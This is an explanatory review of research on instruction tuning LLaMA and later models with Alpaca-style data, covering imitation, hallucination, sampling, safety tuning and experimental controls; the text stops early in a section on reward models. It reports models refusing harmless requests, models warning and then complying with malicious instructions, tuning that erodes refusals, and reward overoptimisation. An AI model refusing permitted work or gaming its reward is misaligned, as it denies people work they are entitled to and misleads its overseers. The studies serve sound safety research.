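In the spring of 2023, many people in the technology industry believed that cheap open models were about to catch up with ChatGPT. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested this by training imitations from three base models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and LLaMA 7B and 13B. The training sets ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The whole Alpaca dataset, including instructions, has fewer than five million.

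They built their main dataset to imitate ChatGPT on all kinds of tasks. It combined about 50,000 conversations from ShareGPT, 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research collection and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on Discord.

About 70 crowdworkers then compared the imitations with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, without knowing which model wrote each answer. They rated roughly 70% of the imitations' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. The quality surprised Gudibande and colleagues at first. Adding more imitation data soon stopped improving the ratings, but using a larger base model kept improving them. GPT-4's ratings showed the same trends.

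The benchmark results were much less favourable. On MMLU, HumanEval and Natural Questions (factual questions, scored by exact match), training on the broad data didn't improve on the base model's scores and sometimes lowered them. More data didn't help, but larger base models did steadily better.

Training for one task worked far better. Gudibande and colleagues took ten question-answer pairs from the Natural Questions validation set and had ChatGPT write 6,000 more in the same style. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions each model answered correctly.

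| Tuning data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT data | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 similar questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31%, so the narrow data closed seven points of the 13B model's 11-point gap. Some of that gain may come from shorter answers. The 6,000 training answers were only a few words long, and exact-match scoring marks a correct answer wrong if it appears inside a chatty sentence. Longer answers could likewise explain part of the drop to 10% and 15%.

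Gudibande and colleagues attribute the crowdworkers' approval to style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, untuned LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, compared with 81% for the model trained on the most imitation data and 83% for a second answer from ChatGPT itself. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%.

In one example, a user asks how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE (both are reinforcement learning methods). The best imitation model gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, much as ChatGPT did, but its explanation was wrong. A rater who didn't know the subject could easily have missed the error.

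Gudibande and colleagues conclude that a modest amount of fine-tuning mostly teaches a model to bring out knowledge it already has, and that open developers should work on better base models. They acknowledge that ChatGPT might have been trained on the benchmark questions, which would exaggerate its lead over the fine-tuned models, and that they tried only supervised training on easily collected data.

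### What better data can add

Wang, Ivison and colleagues replied in their own paper that imitation can bring real improvements if the data cover a wide enough range of skills. They agreed that the open models remained well behind ChatGPT, but some of their datasets greatly improved particular skills. A collection of academic problems with written-out reasoning raised LLaMA-13B's GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.0%. Code-Alpaca, which applies Alpaca's method to programming, raised its HumanEval score from 16.2% to 21.3% with one attempt per problem. In the settings the paper treats as primary, a mixture of seven datasets improved scores on all five ability benchmarks in the first table.

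The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they ran some of the same tests differently. Wang, Ivison and colleagues found that tuning LLaMA-13B on ShareGPT raised its MMLU score by 7.0 points with no examples in the prompt, but by only 1.3 with five, the number Gudibande and colleagues used. On HumanEval, the tuning added 5.5 points when the model had ten attempts at each problem and nothing when it had one. The clearest gain, from 14.5% to 27.0%, was on GSM8K, which Gudibande and colleagues didn't run.

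Larger base models gained less. Tuning on the mixture raised GSM8K scores by 26 points at 13B but only 9 at 65B. On BBH, it raised scores by 4.0 points at 13B and lowered them by 3.7 at 65B. Tuning seems to help most where the base model is weak, and it can damage abilities that are already strong.

Later distillation improved small models' reasoning much more. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model, most of which included long written-out reasoning. Supervised tuning alone made them strong at competition mathematics for their size. The base models were much better than LLaMA-1, so this doesn't show that the same data would have worked in 2023.

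Narrow distillation can still make a model worse at other tasks. In the AllSpark Team's 2026 experiments, training a Qwen model on a teacher's answers improved its work with long documents but made it worse at following ordinary instructions. The pessimism of 2023 now looks wrong about reasoning, because a teacher can demonstrate a method that applies to new problems. Facts are different, because learning one rarely helps a model work out another.

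### Training on answers the model does not know

A training answer may contain a fact that the base model never learned. To lower its loss on that answer, the model has to give a high probability to a name or date that it can't work out from what it has learned. It may memorise the fact, but it may also learn a more general habit of giving specific answers whether or not it has learned the relevant facts. Gudibande and colleagues credit this argument to John Schulman, then at OpenAI, and others, and suggest that developers may even want to avoid imitating better models for this reason.

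Such a habit would produce answers like Alpaca's claim that Tanzania's capital is Dar es Salaam. Taori and colleagues give this as an example of hallucination but don't trace its cause. The city is Tanzania's largest and a former capital, so LLaMA could easily have picked up the mistake in pretraining. A simple way to check would be to ask the untuned model the same question with a few-shot prompt.

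For a controlled test, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google base model, and short factual questions such as where a place is or who founded a company. They first asked the base model each question with ten different few-shot prompts, taking its most probable answer and 16 random samples each time. They then sorted the questions into four groups:

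- Highly known: the most probable answer was always right.
- Maybe known: the most probable answer was sometimes right.
- Weakly known: only a random sample was ever right.
- Unknown: no answer was ever right.

Next, the researchers tuned copies of the model on training sets of equal size, each with a different share of facts the model didn't know, and tested the copies on other questions. The test facts weren't in the training data, so the copies had to rely on what the model had learned in pretraining.

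The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. If training stopped when accuracy on a validation set peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, the unknown facts did almost no harm because the model had learned few of them. After 50 passes it had learned them all, and its accuracy on other questions had fallen. A simple formula fits the results well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

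K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and U is the share made up of unknown facts it has learned. For a training set that is half known and half unknown facts, the formula gives 40.6% if the model learns only the known facts and 36.4% if it learns all of them.

In the most extreme case, a model tuned only on unknown facts, accuracy on test questions from the highly known group fell from 95.6% at its best point to 55.8% after 50 passes through the training data. Training on unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question that were absent from the training data, though the coefficient for unknown facts was smaller there (−3.0).

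Models tuned on maybe-known facts scored 43.6%, compared with 40.5% for models tuned only on highly known facts. Gekhman and colleagues take this as evidence that tuning teaches more than style, because the choice of examples affects how well a model uses knowledge it already has.

They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know". With the half-and-half set, this raised accuracy on the questions the model answered from 43.0% to 61.8%, and accuracy stopped falling with longer training. But the model answered only 58.7% of the questions, so it got about 36% of the whole test right, compared with 43% before. Wrong answers fell from 57% of the test to about 22%.

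### Guessing or interference

The same decline could also occur because new facts overwrite or distort old ones, without the model learning a habit of guessing. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) first repeated the earlier result with newer models. After Qwen 2.5-1.5B was tuned on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts, its accuracy on other known facts fell by about 15 points from a peak of 93%. Accuracy stayed stable when the training data contained only known facts.

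They then invented facts that placed imaginary locations in real countries. Some locations had names built from parts of real ones, such as "Bergadena" (Bergamo and Pasadena), while others had random codes such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned both kinds completely. With a million new facts, the realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by up to 39 points, and the codes lowered it by no more than four. Names with an intermediate similarity to real ones lowered it by an amount in between.

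Kaplan and colleagues explain this with a simplified model of memory. The network represents each subject by a vector k and each possible answer by a vector u. A training step on a new fact changes the score of answer y for an old subject by

η ⟨u_y, u_new − ū⟩ · ⟨k_new, k_old⟩

where η is the learning rate, u_new is the new fact's answer, ū is the average answer vector weighted by the model's current predictions, and angle brackets mark an inner product, which is large for vectors pointing the same way. If Bergadena is in Greece, learning this also pushes Milan towards Greece, by an amount that depends on how similarly the network represents the two places. A random code has a less similar representation, so it does less damage.

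This is good evidence for interference, but it doesn't rule out guessing, because random codes are easy to recognise and a model could learn to guess only about things with strange names. The internal measurements support interference more directly. The network's representations of real places kept drifting when it learned realistic names, but stopped drifting early when it learned codes.

*A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning* (2024) reports that full fine-tuning makes models wrongly borrow words from similar examples in the tuning data. Its conclusion that instruction tuning does not improve knowledge or skills at all is too strong, because tuning on suitable data has produced large gains in mathematics.

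Kaplan and colleagues also tuned Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 15,000 real Alpaca records. They used a larger model to identify the records that contained facts, and wrote questions of the same kind to test what the tuned model still knew. They compared ordinary tuning with two remedies. One trains only the attention layers and leaves the feed-forward layers unchanged. The other, self-distillation, penalises changes in the model's token probabilities from those of an earlier snapshot of the model.

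| Method | Factual accuracy | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 82.0% | 38.8% |
| Ordinary tuning | 79.5% | 50.5% |
| Self-distillation | 85.2% | 52.3% |
| Attention layers only | 86.0% | 47.2% |

Ordinary tuning on Alpaca data lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points compared with the untuned model, leaving it 7.4 points below the best score in any of the runs. This loss is small next to the gain in answering requests. Both remedies left the model more accurate than before tuning, probably because it had learned how to answer such questions and had forgotten less. The experiment used only one small model, so LLaMA-7B might lose more or less.

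### Matching answers to the model's knowledge

Another approach is to remove facts unfamiliar to the base model from the training answers. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, August 2026) compared several ways of doing this with 3,468 English examples from OpenAssistant. The paper's own method, Recall Rewrite, splits each training answer into separate claims. A stronger model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the base model answers every question twice. A claim counts as known if at least two of the questions get an answer that supports it and no more than two get an answer that contradicts it. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or replaces it with a refusal if too little is left.

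One study tuned one copy of Qwen 3 4B on the original answers and another on the rewritten answers, then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and checked the claims against Wikipedia.

| | Original answers | Rewritten answers |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims, as a share of all claims | 36.0% | 56.2% |
| Number of supported claims | 5,061 | 2,561 |
| Refusals | 4 | 252 |

Unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, but supported claims also fell by half. Most refusals concerned people about whom the ordinary model had made things up. On a test that focused less on people in Wikipedia, the share of supported claims rose from 76.6% to 84.2%, with 55 refusals. General abilities hardly changed, except that the model refused 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for creative writing.

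The rewritten data include refusals, which could have produced the improvement by themselves. Becker and colleagues therefore made three versions with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, and varied only the share of known claims among the factual claims they kept. With all claims known, 51.8% of the claims in the biographies were supported, compared with 39.5% with half known and 39.1% with none known. The knowledge in the answers therefore matters, but half was hardly better than none. The model trained only on known claims also refused 214 times, compared with 13 and 4 times for the others, so much of the effect came from declining more often.

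Training on the base model's own answers did not help, because those contain mistakes too. Recall Rewrite avoids this problem but needs many calls to a stronger model for every example. Nobody applied such a check to the original Alpaca data, where the answers came from text-davinci-003 and were not matched to what LLaMA had learned.

### Base and tuned models on mathematics

Tuned models can score lower than their base versions at mathematics, although developers usually report the opposite. In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) gave each model 20 attempts at every problem and counted it as solved if any attempt was right. On GSM8K without examples in the prompt, the base version of Llama 3 70B solved 90.8% of the problems and the tuned version about 58%. With eight worked examples, they solved 95.4% and 91.5%.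 The tuned model had therefore not lost the ability to solve these problems, so tuning must have changed how readily it uses that ability in this test.

The comparison also favours the base models. Munjal and colleagues started each of the base models' attempts with a different likely first token, which produces varied solutions, but used ordinary random sampling for the tuned models. Variety makes it more likely that at least one of twenty attempts is correct, but most users want the first answer to be right.

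On MedCalc, a test of medical calculations, six of the eight base models in the main comparison beat their tuned versions. But the scores for two of them, Llama 3 3B and a SmolLM model of the same size, are identical in six of seven categories, which suggests a copying error. On Math-500, a harder set of problems, tuning helped small models a lot, raising the 3B Llama from 29.0% to 67.2%. Results there also depend on the grading software. The base version of Qwen3-14B led the tuned version by 10.8 points with one program and by 0.8 with another.

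These tuned models had far more elaborate training than Alpaca, often including reinforcement learning, and Munjal and colleagues do not say which part of that training caused the differences. Their results are mainly a warning that a base model's score depends heavily on how researchers get answers from it.

### Sampling from a stated distribution

Tuning also affects how varied a model's answers are. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, told models to choose between options with given probabilities, such as A 70% of the time and B 30%, and repeated each request 200 times. GPT-4o chose A every time. They measured the error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between the requested and actual shares:

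d = ½ Σᵢ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Always choosing A gives ½(0.3 + 0.3), or 0.3. A perfect match gives 0.

Across five target distributions, tuning raised the mean error from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. The base models were still far from perfect.

Most tuned models have had several kinds of training, but Jang and colleagues could compare the stages for OLMo-2 because its developers publish a version from each. The error was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after supervised tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. Supervised tuning alone made sampling worse, and the two later stages together increased the error by more. Further pretraining does not seem to have this effect, since a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mostly non-instruction text had a slightly lower error than the original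 base model.

The tuned models still had the information they needed. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to describe the distribution in a single reply, it gave the right proportions. The same was true, to a lesser degree, of real opinion surveys. Researchers sometimes simulate these surveys by having a model play many respondents and counting the answers. Simulating 100 people with GPT-4o gave an error of 0.46, while asking it directly for the distribution of public opinion gave an error of 0.22.

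## What happens with harmful requests

Alpaca's training taught LLaMA to follow instructions, but not to decline any of them. Stanford acknowledged in the notes to its code that it had not yet tuned Alpaca to be safe and harmless, and asked users to be cautious.

Taori and colleagues used a separate filter, OpenAI's moderation service, to block harmful text in the public demo, and they acknowledged that anyone who trained their own copy could leave it out. According to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023), they closed the demo on 21 March 2023, less than a week after its release, partly because of the filter's shortcomings. They left the data and code online because they had reasoned that releasing such a simple recipe added little risk.

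In supervised tuning, a model learns to refuse the same way it learns any other answer, by imitating examples. If the data pair harmful requests with refusals, training makes refusals more probable after such requests. If every request in the data gets a helpful answer, the model learns to comply with harmful requests too. Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) therefore argue in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* that the better a model follows instructions, the easier it is to get harmful content from it, unless its developers also train it for safety.

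### Toxic output on ToxiGen

Wang, Ivison and colleagues measured toxic output with ToxiGen. They had LLaMA models continue 500 prompts designed to draw out hateful text about each of 14 groups. A separate model, trained to recognise toxic text, then labelled the continuations. The table gives the share it labelled toxic.

| Training data | LLaMA-7B | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.4% | 82.6% |
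| Self-Instruct | 89.0% | 89.3% |
| Code-Alpaca | 84.3% | 92.0% |
| Dolly | 72.1% | 78.9% |
| Alpaca | 63.2% | 58.1% |
| OpenAssistant | 39.2% | 5.2% |
| ShareGPT | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | 3.9% | 1.2% |

The untuned models' high scores are unsurprising, since the most likely continuation of a hateful text is more hateful text. Alpaca tuning lowered the 13B model's score by about 25 points, but most of the model's output was still toxic. Self-Instruct tuning raised the score. The answers in the Self-Instruct data came from GPT-3, a base model with no safety training.

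The effect of Alpaca tuning also varied widely between groups, which the average doesn't show. Tuning cut the 13B model's toxic output from 100% to 13.2% for prompts about Native Americans, but raised it from 39.2% to 86.8% for prompts about Asian people, where the 7B model showed a similar rise. The Alpaca data evidently didn't teach a general rule against hateful text.

The comparison with the untuned models isn't quite even. Wang, Ivison and colleagues cut off the base models' text at the first line break, while the tuned models wrote until they stopped or reached 512 tokens. The different cutoffs could account for some of the change from tuning, but not for the differences between the tuned models.

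### Refusals inherited from the teacher

GPT4-Alpaca has the same instructions as Alpaca, so the drop from 58.1% to 1.2% must come from the answers. If the teacher declines some requests or answers them with warnings, the student learns to do the same, just as it learns the rest of the teacher's style. Most Alpaca instructions are harmless, so GPT-4 can't have had many occasions to refuse outright. The careful tone of its ordinary answers may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the effect of that tone from the effect of the refusals.

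Gudibande and colleagues found that their imitation models also inherited this behaviour from ChatGPT. They tested the models on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that can lead to toxic continuations. The more ChatGPT data they used in training, the less toxic the output became, because the models learned to abstain much as ChatGPT does. They were sceptical of imitation in general, but considered this a real benefit because it saves developers the cost of writing examples of abstaining themselves.

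The models trained on GPT outputs were less toxic than the GPT models themselves. On ToxiGen, ChatGPT scored 27.7% and GPT-4 scored 10.6%, both well above the 13B model trained on GPT-4's answers. Wang, Ivison and colleagues suspect that their models overfitted on refusals and declined anything even moderately toxic, while the GPT models balanced refusing with being helpful. Their version of ToxiGen can't confirm this because it includes only prompts meant to produce hateful text, so a model that refused every request would get a perfect score.

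A model with a low toxicity score may still follow harmful instructions. Bianchi and colleagues found that Guanaco, a LLaMA model tuned on part of the OpenAssistant dataset, gave unsafe answers to 24 of 50 malicious instructions. It often warned that the request might be illegal and then helped anyway.

### Adding safety examples to Alpaca data

Bianchi and colleagues wanted to know how many refusals a training set needs. They started with 2,000 questions that hired testers had used to provoke harmful answers from a chatbot. GPT-3.5 Turbo reworded the questions as instructions and wrote safe answers to them. The researchers then reviewed these answers, most of which were refusals.

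They added between 100 and 2,000 of these examples to 20,000 records from the cleaned Alpaca data, then used LoRA to tune LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and Falcon-7B (another open base model) on each mixture. All three models gave similar results, and the figures below are for LLaMA-7B.

Without safety examples, the model gave unsafe answers to 44 of the first 50 malicious instructions checked. Harmfulness began to fall with only 100 safety examples, and 500 to 1,000, or between 2% and 5% of the training set, were enough to reduce it substantially. OpenAI's moderation service and a model that rated harm from 0 to 4 both showed this decline. With 500 safety examples, the average rating on malicious instructions was 1.22, so some harmfulness remained.

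The added refusals barely reduced general ability. On 300 AlpacaEval prompts, the win rate was 30.2% without safety examples and between 30.8% and 34.2% with them. Scores on three standard benchmarks never fell by more than 0.6 points.

Two further tests showed how much the form of a request matters. When Bianchi and colleagues trained on the original questions instead of the reworded instructions, the model complied with harmful instructions more often. In the second test, even the model trained without safety examples tended to reject a hateful claim when asked whether it agreed, but it had not learned to refuse and would still argue for the claim when told to.

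The 44 unsafe answers may also be evidence about inherited refusals. By then, most of the answers in the cleaned Alpaca data may have come from GPT-4. If so, training on them did little to make LLaMA-7B refuse malicious instructions, even though the same kind of data led to very low ToxiGen scores in the other study. This is only a possibility, because the two studies used different training methods and amounts of data.

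### Refusing harmless requests

Too many safety examples made the model refuse harmless requests. Bianchi and colleagues tested this with 50 XSTest prompts that look dangerous but aren't, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" When the training data included 2,000 safety examples, more than half of the model's answers were overly cautious. Ordinary benchmarks had missed this because they contain few such requests. The researchers suspect the training set needed harmless prompts like these, paired with normal answers.

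*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) suggests that safety-tuned models refuse some harmless requests because the harmful requests in their training data also contain harmless wording, and a model can learn to treat all of it as a cue to refuse. For instance, one of Bianchi and colleagues' examples pairs a request for a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house with a refusal. A model trained on many such examples might become more likely to refuse requests for step-by-step guides in general. A safety-tuning method that accounts for these cues struck a better balance than earlier methods between resisting misuse and answering harmless requests.

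Another approach, proposed in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), is to train a model to be as helpful as it can within a safety policy, judging safety by what the answer contains rather than how the request sounds. The model still refuses when no safe answer is possible, but offers a safe alternative where it can. This was safer than refusal training on requests that could serve either good or bad purposes, and about as safe on openly malicious ones.

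### Refusals before any tuning

A few hundred examples may be enough because base models can already tell harmful requests from harmless ones. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction in chat models' activations that controls whether they refuse. The researchers ran 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions through four chat models and their base versions. The base models' activations also lined up with this direction on harmful instructions but not on harmless ones. Safety tuning may therefore teach models to refuse requests that they could already distinguish from harmless ones.

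Base models sometimes refuse harmful requests, although the same paper asserts that they do not. In a comment under the post *Base LLMs refuse too*, one of the post's authors reports that untuned Pythia-12B refused 13% of harmful requests, and that untuned LLaMA-1 7B refused more often. Pythia's pretraining text dates from 2020, so it can't have learned to refuse from ChatGPT's outputs. People turn down requests in ordinary writing, and a base model can likewise continue a text with a refusal.

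Pythia refused every harmful request when the prompt began with a description of a polite, helpful assistant. But many of its replies were "incompetent refusals", in which a model declines because it supposedly can't do or understand the task. Pythia also often produced nonsense, so its refusal rate isn't a good measure of safety.

A refusal rate can be misleading when a model barely writes the language it is tested in. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a model with no safety tuning for Hausa, a West African language, had a perfect refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts. This was mostly because it could hardly write Hausa. A judge model rated 96.2% of its responses as low quality, and it was also unhelpful on 74.4% of harmless prompts.

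Newer base models can behave in several ways depending on how the answer starts. Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) fixed the first few tokens of Olmo-3-7B's answers, without changing its weights, in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*. When an answer started with an apology, the model tended to refuse harmful and harmless requests alike. A different opening made its refusals more selective, closer to those of its tuned versions. The researchers traced these behaviours to different kinds of training data.

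Some developers now put refusals into pretraining on purpose. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) turned harmful web pages into conversations in which an assistant declines a request and explains why. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added regular reflections on safety during pretraining, which cut the base model's failure rate on a test of harmful completions from 9.89% to 2.92%. A variant of the method cut it to 1.01%.

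Excessive refusal can arise this way too. *Beyond Safe Data* reports that SafeLM, an earlier model with safety pretraining, refused an Alpaca request about a trip to Japan on the grounds that a Shakespearean style would be inappropriate. It refused another for a nappy advertisement on the grounds that SafeLM wouldn't help with children's products.

### Losing refusals through harmless tuning

LLaMA-1 had no safety training that fine-tuning could undo, but many developers now fine-tune chat models that already refuse harmful requests. Tuning such a model on harmless instruction data can unintentionally weaken its refusals. Nearly every example in a set like Alpaca shows a model complying, so training on it can make the model more likely to comply in general.

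Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, compared defences against this on three chat models. They tuned each model on Alpaca instructions with answers from GPT-4o, then tested it on 2,134 harmful requests from existing benchmarks. The table shows how much tuning changed the share of requests that got a harmful answer, in percentage points. A negative number means the model became safer.

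| Defence | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | +17.8 | +4.8 | −0.3 |
| Freezing layers linked to safety | +16.3 | +4.0 | 0.0 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt during use | +15.3 | −4.5 | −3.6 |
| Limiting changes to the first tokens of answers | +3.1 | −0.4 | −3.4 |
| Ordinary safety examples in the training data | +4.0 | −0.8 | −4.5 |
| SafeStyle | −1.8 | −4.9 | −5.7 |

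Xiao and colleagues' own method, SafeStyle, adds 50 of Bianchi and colleagues' safety examples to the training data, reworded to include phrases common in the tuning instructions. Xiao and colleagues argue that tuning teaches a model to link familiar phrasing with compliance, and that refusal examples with the same phrasing break this link.

How much safety is lost depends on the model and the data. Gemma's safety hardly changed after tuning on Alpaca, but all three models became much less safe after tuning on Dolly without a defence. Ordinary safety examples were enough to prevent that, and SafeStyle improved on them by less than a point. Freezing layers helped little with either dataset.

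None of this made the models noticeably less helpful. With SafeStyle, their length-corrected AlpacaEval win rates rose by 2.4 to 2.9 points after Alpaca tuning, compared with 1.6 to 3.2 points without a defence. But AlpacaEval would probably miss the kind of excessive refusal that Bianchi and colleagues found with XSTest.

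## Alpaca tuning as a control in experiments

Many experiments score language models' answers to questions. A base model can fail such a test even if it has the relevant knowledge, because it writes more questions or answers in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognise. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (2025) tested models' knowledge of statistical distributions and found several tasks on which the base version scored zero and the tuned version did not. Such a zero doesn't show whether the base model lacked the knowledge or failed to give an answer that could be scored.

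Tuning the base model on Alpaca data can serve as a control. The records are general requests, so they train the model to answer while teaching it little about the subject of the test.

### Why a ready-made chat model may not do

Companies often don't say how they trained their chat models. Dubois and colleagues gave this as a reason for building AlpacaFarm, a set of tools for experiments on training with human preferences. *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024) excluded all instruction-tuned models for a similar reason. The study aimed to trace test answers back to the training text, and the contribution of the tuning data was hard to measure.

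Even when developers publish everything, a chat model combines the effects of several kinds of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) dealt with this by comparing three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised tuning and one with preference training. Jang and colleagues also varied the strength of a single stage. They took the difference between the tuned and base weights and added a fraction α of it to the base model:

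θ = θ_base + α(θ_tuned − θ_base)

OLMo-2's error in sampling from a stated distribution rose from 0.236 with none of the supervised stage's weight change applied (α = 0) to 0.317 with all of it (α = 1), and to 0.410 with the change exaggerated (α = 1.25). The prompt stayed the same throughout, so only the change in weights can explain the rise.

Researchers who do the Alpaca tuning themselves know exactly which data they added and can compare the result with the same model before tuning.

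### A test with tables

Tabular prediction means working out one column of a table from the others, such as using a customer's contract and bills to predict whether they will leave. A language model can attempt this if a program writes each row as text. Tabula-8B, a version of Llama-3-8B tuned on about 4 million tables, reportedly beat standard methods by 5 to 15 percentage points when few examples were available.

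Gorla and Puduppully (2026), in *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models*, asked whether Tabula-8B had learned about tables or mainly how to answer. They used LoRA to tune another copy of Llama-3-8B for one epoch on about 50,000 records of cleaned Alpaca data, which contain no tables. They compared both tuned models with the untuned one on 165 datasets, with four worked examples in every prompt.

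In 119 of the datasets, the model had to choose between two or more categories. The table gives the average results for these.

| Model | Accuracy | Points above always guessing the commonest class | Datasets where it did no better than that guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 47.7% | −9.4 | 75.6% |
| Tuned on Alpaca | 58.6% | +1.6 | 60.5% |
| Tabula-8B | 63.5% | +6.5 | 50.4% |

The Alpaca model reached 92.2% of Tabula-8B's accuracy without training on any tables, while the untuned model reached 75.0%. But always guessing the most common class would give a raw accuracy of about 57%, which is 90% of Tabula-8B's. The Alpaca model may therefore have learned hardly anything about the task.

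A fairer measure is the share of the improvement over the untuned model that comes from Alpaca tuning, which is 10.9 of 15.8 points, or 69%. But most of that gain only brings the model up to the level of guessing. On a weather dataset, for example, the untuned model scored 0.1%, while always guessing the most common class would have scored 43.8%. A score that far below guessing must mean the model failed to give valid answers. The Alpaca model scored 60.4% and Tabula-8B 77.4%.

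The Alpaca model's accuracy was 1.6 points above guessing, about a quarter of Tabula-8B's 6.5-point lead. Some of Tabula-8B's lead came from contamination, because its training data included all 753 rows of one test set, with the answers. When Gorla and Puduppully removed five datasets with signs of such contamination, Tabula-8B's lead over guessing fell to 4.3 points and the Alpaca model's to 0.3. On the median dataset, neither model beat guessing.

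These results support the claim that Tabula-8B learned little about tables in general. They don't show that an Alpaca model predicts nearly as well as Tabula-8B, because Tabula-8B itself had little success on most of these datasets.

### Ten thousand format examples

In the other 46 datasets, the target was a number, such as a price, and the model had to predict which of four ranges it fell in. Each range contained a quarter of the cases, so random guessing would be right about 25% of the time. The untuned model scored 16.7 points below chance, again probably because many of its answers were invalid.

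Gorla and Puduppully suspected that the unfamiliar answer format was lowering the Alpaca model's scores. They added 10,000 examples in this format from 20 of the datasets to its training data and tested it on the other 26. Its lead over guessing rose from 5.6 points to 25.8, which closed 71.3% of the gap to Tabula-8B's 34.0.

The remaining gap came entirely from 12 datasets of share prices and similar financial data, where Tabula-8B led by 17.9 points. Gorla and Puduppully found several of these datasets in Tabula-8B's training data. On the other 14 datasets, the two models did about equally well, scoring 6.5 and 6.7 points above guessing.

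The 10,000 examples probably taught more than a format, though, because they were real table rows with correct answers. One of the 20 datasets contained share prices for the games company Roblox. In financial tables, the closing price is usually almost the same as the adjusted closing price in another column, so a model can use that column to find the right range. Training on the Roblox rows may have taught this shortcut. On Bitcoin prices, the extra examples raised the Alpaca model's accuracy from 32.6% to 82.9%.

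Researchers could isolate the format by training another copy on the same rows with the answers shuffled. That copy would learn to answer with one of the four ranges but not how to choose between them. Misra, Vinod and Dai did something similar when they gave OLMo worked solutions that were laid out correctly but contained wrong sums.

### AlpacaFarm

AlpacaFarm, released in May 2023, uses the Alpaca model as the starting point for every method it tests, whereas the table study used it as a control. Preference training needs pairs of answers that a judge can compare, and an untuned model would mostly produce rambling text.

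Dubois and colleagues split 42,000 Alpaca records, using 10,000 to tune LLaMA-7B, 10,000 to collect preferences between pairs of its answers, 20,000 as extra instructions for methods that need them, and 2,000 to check progress. All the preference methods then started from the same tuned model, so differences between their results could not come from the initial tuning.

Human judges are expensive, so AlpacaFarm also provides 13 simulated judges, made by prompting OpenAI models in different ways. During training, the software reverses a quarter of their choices at random to imitate human inconsistency. The table gives win rates against text-davinci-003. For the last three rows, the same kind of judge supplied both the training preferences and the final verdicts. PPO is a reinforcement learning method. Best-of-1024 generates 1,024 answers and returns the one that a reward model scores highest,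 and expert iteration trains the model on answers chosen in a similar way.

| Model | Simulated judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, untuned | 11.3% | 6.5% |
| Tuned on 10,000 Alpaca records | 36.7% | 44.3% |
| Then expert iteration | 41.9% | 45.7% |
| Then best-of-1024 | 45.0% | 50.7% |
| Then PPO | 46.8% | 55.1% |

When humans judge the outputs, Alpaca tuning accounts for 38 of the 49 points by which the PPO model outscores untuned LLaMA. Without a score for the Alpaca-tuned model, a researcher might have credited the whole gain to preference training.

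The simulated judges ranked the methods and models in almost the same order as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but they were less useful for training a model that people would like. Human judges preferred the outputs of a PPO model trained on the simulated preferences only 43% of the time, about the same as for the starting model. They preferred those of a PPO model trained on the choices of a single, more consistent GPT-4 prompt 50% of the time.

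The starting model may also have influenced the size of the gains. Judges prefer longer answers, so some of the improvement may come from undoing the brevity the model learned from its teacher. A model first tuned on GPT-4's longer answers would have less to gain from writing at greater length. Dubois and colleagues note that all their models started from LLaMA-7B and that their instructions were fairly simple single requests.

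### Pythia in experiments on reward models

A reward model only approximates what people want. If a language model is trained too hard to maximise its reward, its answers eventually get worse while their scores keep rising. This is called overoptimisation. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) studied it in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, using Pythia models that they first tuned on AlpacaFarm's 10,000 supervised examples to teach the models to follow instructions.

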